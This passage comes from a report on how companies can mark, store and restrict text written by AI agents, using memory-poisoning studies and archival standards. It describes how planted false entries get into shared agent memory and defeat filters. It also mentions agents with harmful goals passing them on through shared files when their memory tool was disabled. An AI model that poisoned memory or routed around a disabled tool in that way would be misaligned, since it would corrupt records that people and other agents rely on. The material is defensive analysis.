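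When many agents can write to the same record, a false statement has more chances to get in. On OpenClaw, false statements that looked like ordinary facts entered memory in only 8.33% of cases. If twenty agents read the same document and each had an independent 8.33% chance of storing the statement, the chance that at least one did so would be about 82%. Agents running on the same model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a single agent that stores the statement exposes every agent that reads the record. Those readers may offer little resistance, as Li, Wang and colleagues found with agents that answered from a shared store alone.

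A large shared store also contains many more entries that compete with a planted one, and the results with a well-filled memory suggest that this helps protect against it. It probably helps least when the planted entry closely matches a common question. For example, few other entries would cover what to do when the ordering service goes down.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 1,227 cases on ten language models and found that false content corrupted behavior more often when it arrived through a tool or a message from another agent than when a user typed it. In a company where agents pass work to each other, most entries arrive through these channels. *MemPoison* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, describes existing workplace chat assistants that summarize many people's conversation into one shared memory, and clinical assistants that write up consultations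 in records that several care providers later read.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment on agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals. When the memory tool was disabled, some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. Harmful content could spread in a similar way at a company that protects agent memory but lets the same agents edit its wiki freely.

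Shared records are also exposed to attackers that the tests excluded. Dash and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not pose as a user or write to the memory directly. A dishonest contractor with an account on the ticketing system can do both, and so can anyone who steals an employee's login.

### Checks at the moment of writing

Many companies use filters that look for malicious instructions in incoming text. Dash and colleagues tested four and found that none worked well against memory poisoning. The best caught 68% of planted texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of planted texts with explicit signs of an instruction, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. The alternative is to check what an agent is about to store.

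In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested such checks on five agents that handle email and calendars, each with four language models. Without a defense, the agents stored about 98% of the planted texts, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the agents did. A check that asked a language model whether an entry would be useful later stopped few attacks with three of the four models. With the fourth, it stopped more but also blocked many legitimate entries.

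Under the strictest policy, a language model first scores each proposed entry on seven points, including its potential for harm, its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. If the harm score is too poor, the software rejects the entry immediately. Otherwise, it combines the other six scores and compares the result with a threshold. A second language model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first model.

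With three of the four models, this policy cut the share of planted texts that the agents stored to about 15%. It failed with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which still stored 77%. Adding a second check when the agent retrieved an entry brought overall attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents became only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues asked them questions about a simulated working week and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched a reference. In detailed results for one agent, the score did not change noticeably with one model and fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the others.

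These results are encouraging, but the attackers did not know about the defense and so did not try to get around it. The test also used a simulated working week, and a real company's records probably contain more unusual but true entries, which a strict policy may reject.

Gao and colleagues tested a simpler check, which compares each new entry with what the agent already has in memory. It cut the share of cases in which planted content corrupted the agent's behavior from 62.55% to 20.09%, while accuracy on tasks without planted content fell from 94.40% to 93.71%. The check worked best against single, obviously harmful entries, where the corruption rate fell to 4.77%. It was weaker when the harm was spread over several harmless-looking entries (22.54%) or when an entry mattered only in a particular later situation (27.80%). Checking entries one at a time cannot fully solve these cases. Checking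 entries both when they were written and when they were retrieved lowered the overall corruption rate to 10.7%, with similar accuracy on tasks without planted content.

Keeping the source with the entry is another option, and it seems to have little downside. When Zhan and colleagues required memory-writing software only to keep a particular claim, it recorded 55.8% of the claims the user had not endorsed with too much authority. That figure dropped to 9.9% when they also required it to preserve who had said the claim, how certain the speaker was and whether the user had endorsed it. The software still kept almost as many claims as before. In a separate test, they had software label each memory with what it could authorize. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at around 40%.

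The labels in that test marked user statements as authoritative and tool output as unendorsed. This is reasonable for deciding whether an agent may change somebody's profile or book a meeting. It would work poorly for finding the cause of an outage, because an employee's guess would rank above the server's disk log. A company needs to record separately who authorized an action and what evidence supports a claim.

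Most of these defenses would also let honest errors through. For example, the closing note on ticket 4127 looks harmless and useful, contradicts nothing in the store and gives no instructions. If it received full marks on those points and on sensitivity, 0.8 for coming from an internal source, and zero for verifiability because it cites no evidence, it would score 0.84 under the strictest policy of Torres and colleagues, where the pass mark is 0.4. Verifiability counts for only a tenth of the total, which makes sense in a defense against outsiders. To stop the certificate article, the company would have to reject entries for missing evidence alone.

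## How should agent-written content be marked?

A company can reject an entry for missing evidence only if it can see what evidence the entry has. A mark is structured information that stays with an entry and shows this evidence, so nobody has to guess it from the prose. The mark on the certificate article should show the new engineer who or what produced the text, under whose authority, from which sources and when. It should also show whether anyone has checked the text and how long it remains valid.

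### From archival attributes to a mark

Archivists answered most of these questions for electronic records more than twenty years ago. Requirement A.1 in InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) is that every record be inextricably linked to its attributes. The table compares those attributes with what a reader of agent-written text needs to know.

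| What the reader needs to know | Closest attribute in A.1 | What agent-written text needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced it | Writer and originator | The agent and its version, named as the drafter |
| Under whose authority | Author and handling office | The policy that lets an agent write this kind of entry |
| From which sources | Archival bond and attachments | The exact revisions and log extracts behind each claim |
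| When | Dates of creation, receipt, filing and transmission | The date of the last change in substance |
| Whether anyone checked it | Annotations | Who checked it, when and against what |
| Until when it holds | None | A date for checking it again |

The archival bond links records of the same activity, so it covers only part of what a reader needs to know about sources. An agent may also have relied on a vendor's manual or a web page. A.1 has no expiry date because a closed ticket remains evidence of what happened that night, but instructions can become wrong as soon as somebody replaces the server.

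InterPARES describes the "inextricable" link as conceptual, so a profile that the system keeps with each record is enough. If the system also copies the profile's values into a separate register, the register corroborates them, and a company could use it to notice when an entry has lost its mark.

### Metadata and paradata

Several of the additions in the table are paradata. *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, 2022) brought this term into archival work from fields such as survey research. It defines paradata as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process information resources, and about the people who carry out those procedures.

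Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, explain that ordinary metadata are evidence of a record's identity and integrity, while paradata are evidence of how it came about and how people managed it. For ticket 4127, the ticket number and closing date are metadata. The paradata include the agent's version, its standing instructions, the log lines it read and the head of support's decision to allow automatic closing.

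A case study at the Bank of Canada identified technical and organizational paradata. The technical kind includes training data, logs of the tool in use and the vendor's documentation. The organizational kind includes the policy on AI, staff training and the assessment of the tool's effects. Feliciati and Duranti, like Huvila, insist on both. Laws seldom specify how much paradata to keep. In *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) compared AI rules and frameworks from five jurisdictions and found that they clearly imply record-keeping, but that it can be hard to tell which documents would be enough.

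Most paradata are too long for a mark, and many are the same for thousands of tickets. The mark should contain the few items a reader needs before acting, with a link to the rest. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, recommends distinguishing raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. If the mark on ticket 4127 included this distinction, it would show that the agent observed the restart but only inferred the cause.

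### Google's Open Knowledge Format

Version 0.2 of Google's Open Knowledge Format (OKF), released on 24 July 2026, puts many of these items into a simple form. It stores an organization's knowledge as a folder of text files, one for each database table, metric or runbook. Each file begins with a header of labelled fields. McVeety and Hormati explain that most people and programs read only the header, so it should contain what they need to decide whether to open the file. Only the `type` field is required.

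The `sources` field lists the materials the content is based on. Each entry needs an address a reader can follow or a description such as "all queries in project X". An entry can also give the source's author, how often people use the source and when it last changed. A footnote in the text can point to a particular source to show which claim depends on it.

The `generated` field records who or what produced the current content and the date of its last meaningful change. The `verified` field lists later confirmations, each with a name and a time. Google separates the two because the writer and the checker may be different. In both fields, an agent is identified by its producer and version, a person by the prefix "human:", and an automated job by the prefix "process:".

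The `status` field can be draft, stable or deprecated. The `stale_after` field gives the date after which somebody should verify the content again. Google chose a fixed date over a period such as "90 days" so that a program only has to compare it with the current date. In Google's sample files for an invented retailer, the definition of revenue goes stale at the end of 2026 because the finance team re-approves its policies every January.

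The default for `status` is a poor choice for agent-written text. A file without a status counts as stable, so if an agent leaves the field out, its file gets the most favorable value. A company that adopts the format should treat a file without a status as a draft.

### Deriving a trust tier

Readers can tell from the `verified` field who, if anyone, has checked a file. A file without the field is unverified. It is machine-confirmed if only agents or automated jobs have confirmed it, and human-reviewed if at least one person has.

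Enola.dev's *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026) is an agent-written article with such a header. The header names Google's reference agent, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, as the producer and lists the format's specification as the source. It has no `verified` field, so a reader should treat the article as unverified, however sensible it sounds.

The rule, as McVeety and Hormati describe it, depends on who confirmed a file but not on when. If an engineer approves an article on Monday and an agent rewrites it on Tuesday, the article still counts as human-reviewed because her name remains in the list, even though she never saw the current text. A program that applies the tiers should therefore ignore any confirmation older than the date in `generated`.

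The format has no field for a trust score. McVeety and Hormati argue that a score is subjective, doesn't transfer between readers and goes out of date as soon as somebody writes it down. Each reader can instead apply its own threshold to the underlying signals. An executive dashboard might show only human-reviewed figures, while a test system accepts anything. A developer looking for ideas could read the unverified certificate article without much risk, but the incident agent should not act on it.

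The tiers are advisory and do not control access. The format has no authentication and does not sign provenance, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade news site. Anyone who can edit a file can therefore add "human:" and a colleague's name. The format is also new. According to *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026), an independent user's notes, Google made all the software that read or wrote the format when it launched in June, but outside developers have since built tools, including one that signs provenance.

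### PROV, C2PA and watermarks

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes provenance as a network of entities, activities and agents, where an agent can be a person, an organization or software. In PROV's terms, the certificate article derives from the closing note, the act of closing the ticket generated the note, and the support agent acted on behalf of the head of support. OKF has no field for recording on whose behalf an agent acted. PROV also makes it easier for software to follow a long chain of sources, but few engineers would want to read PROV records during an outage. A company can store the full chain in PROV and show readers a short header. LOKF, an extension by outside developers, already maps OKF's fields to PROV terms.

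The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed credentials. A credential records where a file came from and who edited it. Its cryptographic signature lets software detect later changes but does not show that the content is true. Credentials provide the signing that OKF lacks and are useful for finished files, such as an incident report that the company sends to a regulator. They are awkward for a wiki page, which needs a new credential after every edit, and the credential is lost when somebody copies a paragraph into a chat.

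A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* explains that paraphrasing can remove the pattern and that an attacker can imitate it in text the model never wrote. The pattern is even harder to detect in a thirty-word closing note, which contains few word choices, and the next agent will probably reword the note. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the note, which the company already knows from its login records. Watermarks are therefore more useful for text from outside the company.

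### The mark for the certificate article

The table shows the mark for the article that the knowledge agent wrote from ticket 4127. The names and dates in the table are invented. The company added the fields without code formatting, as OKF allows.

| Field | As the agent would have left it | As a sound system would require it |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Article | Runbook |
| `generated` | knowledge_agent/2.1, 3 March 2026, 04:00 UTC | The same, but stamped by the system |
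| Account | Missing | svc-knowledge, owned by a named platform engineer |
| Authority | Missing | Owner of the ordering-service runbooks; not yet issued |
| `sources` | Ticket 4127 | Ticket 4127, revision 2, drafted by support_agent/5.0; server log for 02:00 to 03:00 |
| Basis of the cause | Missing | Inferred by support_agent/5.0; no evidence cited |
| `verified` | Missing | Missing until somebody checks the cause against the server's logs |
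| `status` | Missing, so it counts as stable | Draft |
| `stale_after` | Missing | 2 April 2026 |
| Link to paradata | Missing | Instructions, retrieved text and commands from both agents' sessions |

Nothing in the agent's version is false, and it meets every requirement of the format. A careful reader could work out that the article is unverified and that its only source is another agent's note. But the reader would also see a stable article with no expiry date, and would have to open the ticket to learn that nobody had looked for the cause.

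The version on the right still contains the mistake about the certificate, but it shows that the claim has no evidence. That is enough for the incident agent's software to withhold the article and for the new engineer to look elsewhere. The expiry date is a matter of judgment, and here the company allows a month for somebody to check a draft before it lapses.

### Marks that the agent fills in itself

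An agent can mark its own writing incorrectly. The header of the Enola.dev article gives midnight on 1 July 2026 as the time of the last change to version 0.2 of the OKF specification. Google released that version on 24 July and changed the specification again in August, so the date is almost certainly wrong and looks like a guess. The error is harmless in this case, but the agent could as easily have guessed at a source.

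*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) notes that models often answer incorrectly when asked afterwards where an answer came from, so asking the agent is not enough. The paper presents software that searches for a small part of the input from which the model reaches the same answer. For ticket 4127, the search might return the line about the expired certificate, which would show what the agent based its conclusion on, but not whether the conclusion was right.

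Models that read an entry may also accept its stated source without checking it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models a value that a user attributed either to a calculator or to their own belief. All nine adopted the value more often when the user mentioned a calculator, although nothing proved that there was one. Models may likewise put too much trust in a closing note where an agent writes "the logs confirm". An agent can also attribute information to the wrong source when summarizing it. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the agent stores this as the user's own workflow.

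The system that saves an entry should label it with everything the system can detect directly, including the account, the agent's version, the time and the documents the agent opened. The agent should not be able to edit those fields or add a confirmation under somebody else's name.

Only the agent can state which document it used for which claim, and whether it observed or inferred something. The system's list will include every document the agent opened, which is too broad to show what supports each claim. The agent's own list will be more precise but sometimes wrong. It makes sense to keep both so that software can flag a citation to a document the agent never opened. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that applies this idea by tying the citations in an answer to the items the reader opened.

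### Marks lost in copying, merging and summarizing

Software can lose a correct mark when it merges, updates or condenses records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes how one team's software merged similar lessons and rebuilt each header from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now have an automatic test that checks that a merge preserves the number of cases behind the lessons. *Agent Zero Memory* compares several memory products and finds that Mem0 loses provenance when it updates an entry and that Mastra keeps none when it condenses its log.

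Missing fields can also change a mark's meaning. According to *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)*, one of Google's tools for moving files into its data catalog carries seven header fields, but not `verified`, `status` or `stale_after`. A deprecated article would arrive without its status and would count as stable, the format's default. PPC Land describes a setup with thirteen fields, but the catalog's search still cannot filter on `verified`. Before relying on a mark, a company should send a few test entries through every system that copies them and compare the headers.

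Summaries lose judgments about sources as well as the sources themselves. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, wrote 100 sets of web pages in which several pages repeat one claim from a single weak source. When asked directly, the 2024 model GPT-4o correctly classified 97 of the 100 as weakly sourced. But when it answered from its own summary, without the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 cases. Attaching its earlier judgment as a label reduced this to three. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field, so the label can take either form as long as later steps cannot reword it.

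Merging entries that have different marks creates another problem, because the software has to give the result a single mark. Choosing the higher level of trust would let false text through. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested the lower level in a simulation of office work. When the software merged a user's statement with text from outside, the result counted as untrusted and eventually expired, so careful models asked again for details the user had already given. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about such details. The problem went away when the software kept trusted and untrusted entries separate.

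People and agents often work on the same page, so a single mark for the whole page is misleading. If the new engineer corrects one command in the certificate article, the system might record that she produced the current version, and readers would then assume that she also stands behind the stated cause. Marking every sentence would be tedious and make the page hard to read. A reasonable compromise is to mark separately the statements that people act on, such as causes and instructions, and leave the rest to the revision history. Library catalogs offer a precedent. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a report from a group of librarians and archivists led by the Library of Congress, mentions a field in the standard catalog format that records whether software generated particular parts of an entry.

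### Do people rely less on text with an AI label?

Experiments on labels have mostly used news, images and advice, so their results may not apply to engineers reading a runbook. The clearest finding is that people think less of text labelled as AI-written, whatever its quality. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes another in which the label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true and whether or not AI had written them. The experimenters thought that readers took the label to mean that no person had supervised the text, which would be wrong for a page that an engineer had carefully corrected.

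People may think less of a text and still act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Simply telling people that they were dealing with AI had no detectable effect. Stronger warnings about flattery slightly lowered their trust in the system but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. An "AI-generated" label alone on ticket 4127 might therefore not have led the new engineer to check the disk.

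Labels can also discourage honesty about AI use. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, and *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An employee who expects to lose trust has a reason to leave the label off, which is another argument for having the system apply it.

### Do models?

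The author's name has little effect on how models judge an answer. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) showed models the same proposed answers with different stated authors. The models rated answers attributed to themselves about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer in the comparison regardless of the stated author. Models also do not reliably weigh one source against another. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), a source's reliability had almost no correlation with how far GPT-5 Mini changed its answer, even when the prompt stated that the model had verified what the source said.

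Labels that state whether an entry is trusted are much more effective. Motwani had six models handle payments and contact details over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 false items planted in outside documents for each model. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action. In the last column, the software also blocked actions triggered by untrusted entries unless the simulated user approved them.

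| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The failures came mainly when there was no trusted entry. Llama then acted on the untrusted entry in 347 of 349 cases. The incident agent also had no trusted alternative, because the certificate article was the only one that matched the alarm. A company may change its model at any time, so it should not depend on the model to respect a label.

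With no planted items, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The agent needed one exchange with the user before it could act on each legitimate fact from outside. The planted texts were simple and the user was simulated, so real attackers may do better and real users may be less patient.

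Models that follow labels also follow incorrect ones. When Jiao and colleagues incorrectly labeled a weak source as independent, four older OpenAI models presented the source's claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. They never did so when the label was correct. A false "human-reviewed" label could therefore do more damage than no label.

These results also raise a problem for Google's decision to record signals and leave the judgment to the reader. Jiao and colleagues gave the small model GPT-4o-mini a full map of which page cited which, and it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established. When they told it that the source was weak, it got none wrong. Weaker models apparently cannot reliably draw that conclusion from the signals. But Google's objection to stored scores still holds, because a stored judgment goes out of date. The company can meet both concerns by storing the signals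 and having ordinary software work out the tier each time an agent retrieves the entry. The agent then receives a plain statement, such as "unverified: do not act on this".

### If every entry has the label

One objection is that a label on everything gives readers no information. This objection would apply to notices like Western Australia's if agents wrote nearly all of a company's articles.

For a bare label this is right, and information theory gives a measure of it. A yes-or-no label that appears on a share q of entries can give a reader, on average, at most

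−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about anything, including whether the entry is true. If half of the entries have the label, the limit is one bit. If 98% have it, the limit is 0.14 bits. The other fields do not have this problem. Suppose that somebody has verified 10% of the entries. The limit for that field is 0.47 bits, more than three times as much, even if agents wrote every entry.

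Labelling only some entries, such as the riskiest, can make the unlabelled ones seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this implied truth effect, which occurs even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that people lose trust in AI-written text when they believe it is mixed with human writing, as it is in most company wikis. It is therefore better to put the same fields on every entry, including those that people write, so that nobody reads a missing label as a guarantee.

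The producer field is worth keeping even when it nearly always names an agent. Readers may learn little from it, but if one version of the support agent turns out to guess at causes, the company can use the field to find everything that version wrote.

Readers don't need to see all the fields at once. The Federation of American Scientists recommends making provenance available within one click and notes that people are often more receptive to context than to a verdict alone. The certificate article could open with the sentence "Nobody has checked this cause, and the only source is an agent's closing note." That would give the engineer a reason to check the disk before renewing anything.

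## Where should agents be allowed to write?

The mark on the certificate article shows that nobody has checked the cause, but the new engineer sees it only after a search has returned the article. If the knowledge agent cannot save articles in the trusted store, neither she nor the incident agent has to notice the mark. Most of the necessary limits are ones that archivists worked out for office staff in the 1990s.

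### Duranti's controls on creating records

Duranti lists six controls that make electronic records more reliable. Each suggests a rule for agents.

| Duranti's control | Rule for agents | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formats and templates | Agents fill in a fixed form that accepts "not established" as an answer | The root-cause field takes either a cause with evidence or "not established" |
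| Authentication methods set in advance for each type of record | The system stamps every entry with the agent's own account, and some kinds of entry also need a person's approval | A closing note needs only the stamp, but a runbook needs its owner's approval |
| Access privileges tied to competence | An agent gets rights to particular classes of records, and never more than the person who answers for it | The support agent can write to tickets but not to the knowledge base |
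| Workflow rules | An agent can write only what the current step calls for, and the right ends with the step | The agent can add to ticket 4127 until the ticket closes |
| Restricted access to the technology | An agent has no tool or password for stores it may not change | The support agent has no login for the wiki |
| Audit trail | The system logs every access and change, and agents cannot alter the log | Investigators can see that the agent never opened the disk log |

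Agents have no competence in the diplomatic sense, so their privileges have to come from someone who has it. This is easy to get wrong when many people share one agent. If the knowledge agent can edit every runbook, a trainee who cannot edit any of them can ask the agent to do it. When a bot makes edits for other users, Wikipedia's bot policy requires its operator to verify who is ordering the edit and disclose that person's name publicly. The person also needs the skill to judge the edit. A company could similarly have its agent check the requester's rights as well as its own.

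In *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*, Duranti and MacNeil distinguish controls that prevent bad records from controls that help people verify records afterwards. Access privileges, workflow rules and physical restrictions are preventive, while the audit trail is for verification. Logging doesn't slow anybody down, but relying on the audit trail alone is a poor choice when agents can write records, because other agents may act on a bad entry long before a person opens the log.

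An instruction such as "do not edit the wiki" is weaker than either kind of control, because the agent may misread it or follow planted text that contradicts it. It is safer not to give the agent a tool that can edit the wiki.

### Four stores

The British Columbia team also set rules for where people could make records. Archives & Museum Informatics' *Rules for Activities Involved in MANAGE ARCHIVAL FRAMEWORK* (1998) divides an agency's system into individual spaces for officers, group spaces for teams, and a general space that the records office controls. Officers write and revise in the individual and group spaces. Nobody can make a record in the general space. Records enter it from elsewhere, and most need a fuller profile to do so than they needed as drafts.

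A company with AI agents needs one more store, a queue for the entries agents send. Under the team's rules, the general space receives whatever an officer sends there as an original, which was reasonable because the officer had the authority to send it. When an agent sends an entry, it should wait in the queue until someone with that authority decides whether it belongs in the general space.

| Store | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
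|---|---|---|
| An agent's private notes | That agent | That agent, and staff who are investigating its work |
| Shared working store | The agents and staff of one team | The same team, with every entry marked as unchecked |
| Queue of proposed entries | Agents and staff, who can add proposals but not change them afterwards | The people who decide on them, and whoever proposed them |
| Trusted store | Only the system, after an approval | All staff and agents with a right to the subject |

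An agent can copy its own notes to the working store without asking anyone, as long as the system adds the mark. An agent or employee proposing an entry for the trusted store has to state the type of record, the owner of that type, and the evidence for each claim that people will act on. Software can send back proposals that are missing any of these. It should also freeze the text when a proposal arrives, so the owner approves exactly the words that readers will see.

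Only the owner of that kind of record, or a person the owner has named, should be able to promote an entry to the trusted store. For a runbook, this might be the engineer responsible for the service. No agent, including the one that drafted the entry, should be able to promote it, because agents can't be held accountable for the result. After the person approves the entry, the system copies it into the trusted store, so no agent needs a password for that store.

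An owner can reasonably let software promote some facts automatically. For example, the time of a restart can go straight from the server's log into the ticket. The owner then approves a rule instead of each entry, and should choose only facts that the software copies without interpreting.

An agent that revises a runbook needs a copy to work on, and the 1998 rules allow a record to leave the general space only as a copy with its profile attached. Altering a record in a group space creates a draft of another record and leaves the original unchanged. The agent's revision would therefore go through the queue like a new entry, even if the owner approved the previous version last week.

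With these stores, the night of ticket 4127 would have gone much the same until the closing note. The support agent would have recorded the restart, entered "not established" as the cause, and put its guess about the certificate in the working store. The knowledge agent might still have written its article and sent it to the queue, but the software would have returned it because it had no evidence for the cause.

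### Search has to respect the same boundaries

None of this helps if an agent searches every store at once. An unchecked note may match a question better than an approved article because the note repeats the wording of the alarm. Once the model has read both, it may not reliably tell them apart.

Working stores also tend to be larger than trusted ones. Suppose a company has 1,800 working notes and 200 trusted articles, all equally likely to match a question. Agents using a combined search would mostly read notes, even though the company had carefully reviewed the articles. A search that returned five passages would include no trusted article about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

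The safest design is a separate index for each store, with the trusted store as the default. An agent investigating a new fault may need the working store, so it can have a second search tool that labels every result as unchecked. The software should stop the agent from changing anything based on those results alone. No agent should be able to search the queue, because agents would then read proposals before they had been promoted.

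The most important case is when the trusted store has no answer. Many search tools are designed to return the nearest match, however poor, and a developer may add a fallback to the working store. In Motwani's tests, one model acted on an untrusted entry almost every time when it had nothing else to use. The search should therefore report that no approved article exists, and the incident agent should call an engineer. She can open the working store herself, knowing that its entries are unchecked, since an unchecked idea may well be better than none during an incident.

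### Six rights, granted separately

The 1998 rules separate several rights that many products bundle into a single "editor" role. Both the office that handles a matter and the records office can annotate the matter's records, but nobody can modify a record after it is classified. Only the records office can transfer or destroy records.

Creating an entry adds to the store. Annotating an entry attaches a comment without changing the text, while editing changes the text itself. Moving an entry can hide it from its readers, or promote it if the destination is the trusted store.

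A record's class often determines who can see it and how long the organization keeps it, so an agent that is allowed to classify records can also cause them to be deleted later. IDM's *Why AI won't save your records program* (2026), an essay by the retired records consultant Nigel Carruthers-Taylor, warns that an AI system may put an important record on a short retention schedule and so destroy evidence.

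Diplomatics also distinguishes records that create an act from records that only prove an act that was already complete. Duranti and MacNeil call the first kind dispositive, and give the example of the electronic record that admits a patient to a hospital. An agent that logs the wrong time for a restart doesn't change when the restart happened, but an agent that adds a sentence to a policy gives staff a new rule, so agents should have the fewest rights over dispositive records.

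The table applies these ideas to official records. Agents can do more with their own drafts in a working store.

| Record | An agent may do alone | An agent may propose | An agent may not do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident ticket | Create, annotate, classify by fault and urgency, move between support teams | Edit | Delete | Speed matters, and staff can easily reverse a wrong routing |
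| Runbook | Annotate | Create, edit, classify | Move, delete | Readers carry out the instructions step by step |
| Meeting minutes | Annotate | Create, classify | Edit after approval, move, delete | Only the people at the meeting can say what they decided |
| Customer or patient file | Create entries that software copies from another system, such as a payment | Create other entries, annotate | Edit, classify, move, delete | An error may harm someone who never sees the file |
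| Policy | Nothing | Annotate | Create, edit, classify, move, delete | Changing the text changes the rule |

One debatable choice is letting agents annotate runbooks, since a wrong comment can appear beside a correct instruction. It is still worth allowing because an agent that has just seen a step fail has information the owner needs, and commenting leaves the instruction unchanged. The comment should carry its own mark, and agents should not treat it as part of the procedure.

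Allowing agents to add notes is more dangerous in a patient file. A note such as "possible penicillin allergy" can change a doctor's choice of drug, so a clinician should review even an annotation before it enters the file. If a hospital decides that warnings are too urgent to wait, it could send the proposed note to the clinician on duty immediately, without first adding it to the file.

Letting an agent write minutes is risky because it can confuse a suggestion with a decision, as the memory systems Zhan and colleagues tested often did. The chair can correct this error in a draft. After approval, people may already have acted on the minutes, so any correction should be a new, dated entry.

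Nobody needs an agent to decide what to delete. An ordinary scheduled job can remove records when their retention period ends.

### Add entries instead of overwriting them

A wrong addition leaves the correct text in place, while a wrong edit can remove the text that would have exposed the mistake. Additions are also easier to check. A reviewer can read a new sixty-word paragraph in full, but few people will compare two versions of an eight-hundred-word page that an agent has reworded throughout. This is why the damage that Laban and colleagues found after repeated edits is hard to notice.

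An agent should therefore add by default. There are several possible exceptions, and not all of them hold up.

Even spelling corrections, which seem the safest edits to allow, may need review. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, bots should not normally correct spelling, grammar or punctuation without supervision, because these changes depend on context. The risk of a wrong correction is greater in technical records, where an odd spelling may be the name of a server. Agents can propose such corrections, and reviewers can approve them quickly.

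Status fields are an exception. Staff want to see whether the ordering service is up now without reading through last month's values, so the agent can overwrite the displayed value if the system logs each change.

Runbooks need something similar, because an engineer in an outage needs one current set of instructions and has no time to work through corrections. The system can show her the latest approved version and keep the earlier ones, so updating a runbook doesn't erase its history.

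Passwords and personal data are the hardest case because adding a correction leaves them visible. If an agent pastes one patient's results into another patient's file, somebody has to remove them. It makes sense to let an agent hide such text immediately and note that it has done so, while a person decides whether to delete it. Hiding is reversible, so a false alarm does little harm.

An agent can also overwrite its private notes, which would otherwise grow without limit, as long as the system saves a copy of any note the agent acts on.

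### What happened on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful precedent because anyone can edit it and its volunteers have regulated automated editing for years. Under its bot policy, an operator needs separate approval for each task. A group of experienced users usually approves a short trial first, during which the operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. The bot edits from its own account, whose page names the operator, and the operator stays responsible for any damage.

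Several details carry over to companies. Bots should run slowly enough for people to review their edits, and they need explicit approval to exceed twenty edits a minute. Any plan to create pages on a large scale also needs approval. One option for such projects is to put the new pages in a project area and promote each one to the public site after human editors have reviewed it. A bot that edits only its operator's own pages needs no approval, much like an agent with private notes.

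The community makes exceptions for some context-sensitive edits. For example, it may let a bot revert vandalism unsupervised if it has accepted the bot's rate of false alarms. A company could similarly let an agent write one kind of entry directly after measuring how often the agent gets such entries wrong, provided the owner accepts that error rate.

Wikipedia's bot rules predate language models, and volunteers have since added stricter rules for AI-written text. The November 2025 guideline quoted by Willison (2025) only barred editors from using language models to write new articles from scratch. In February 2026, the German-language Wikipedia adopted a comprehensive ban with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The English-language site followed on 20 March. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors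 adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

English Wikipedia's guideline bans using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes its two exceptions, for translation and for basic copyedits to an editor's own writing. A human must review the copyedits, which must not add new content. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in October.

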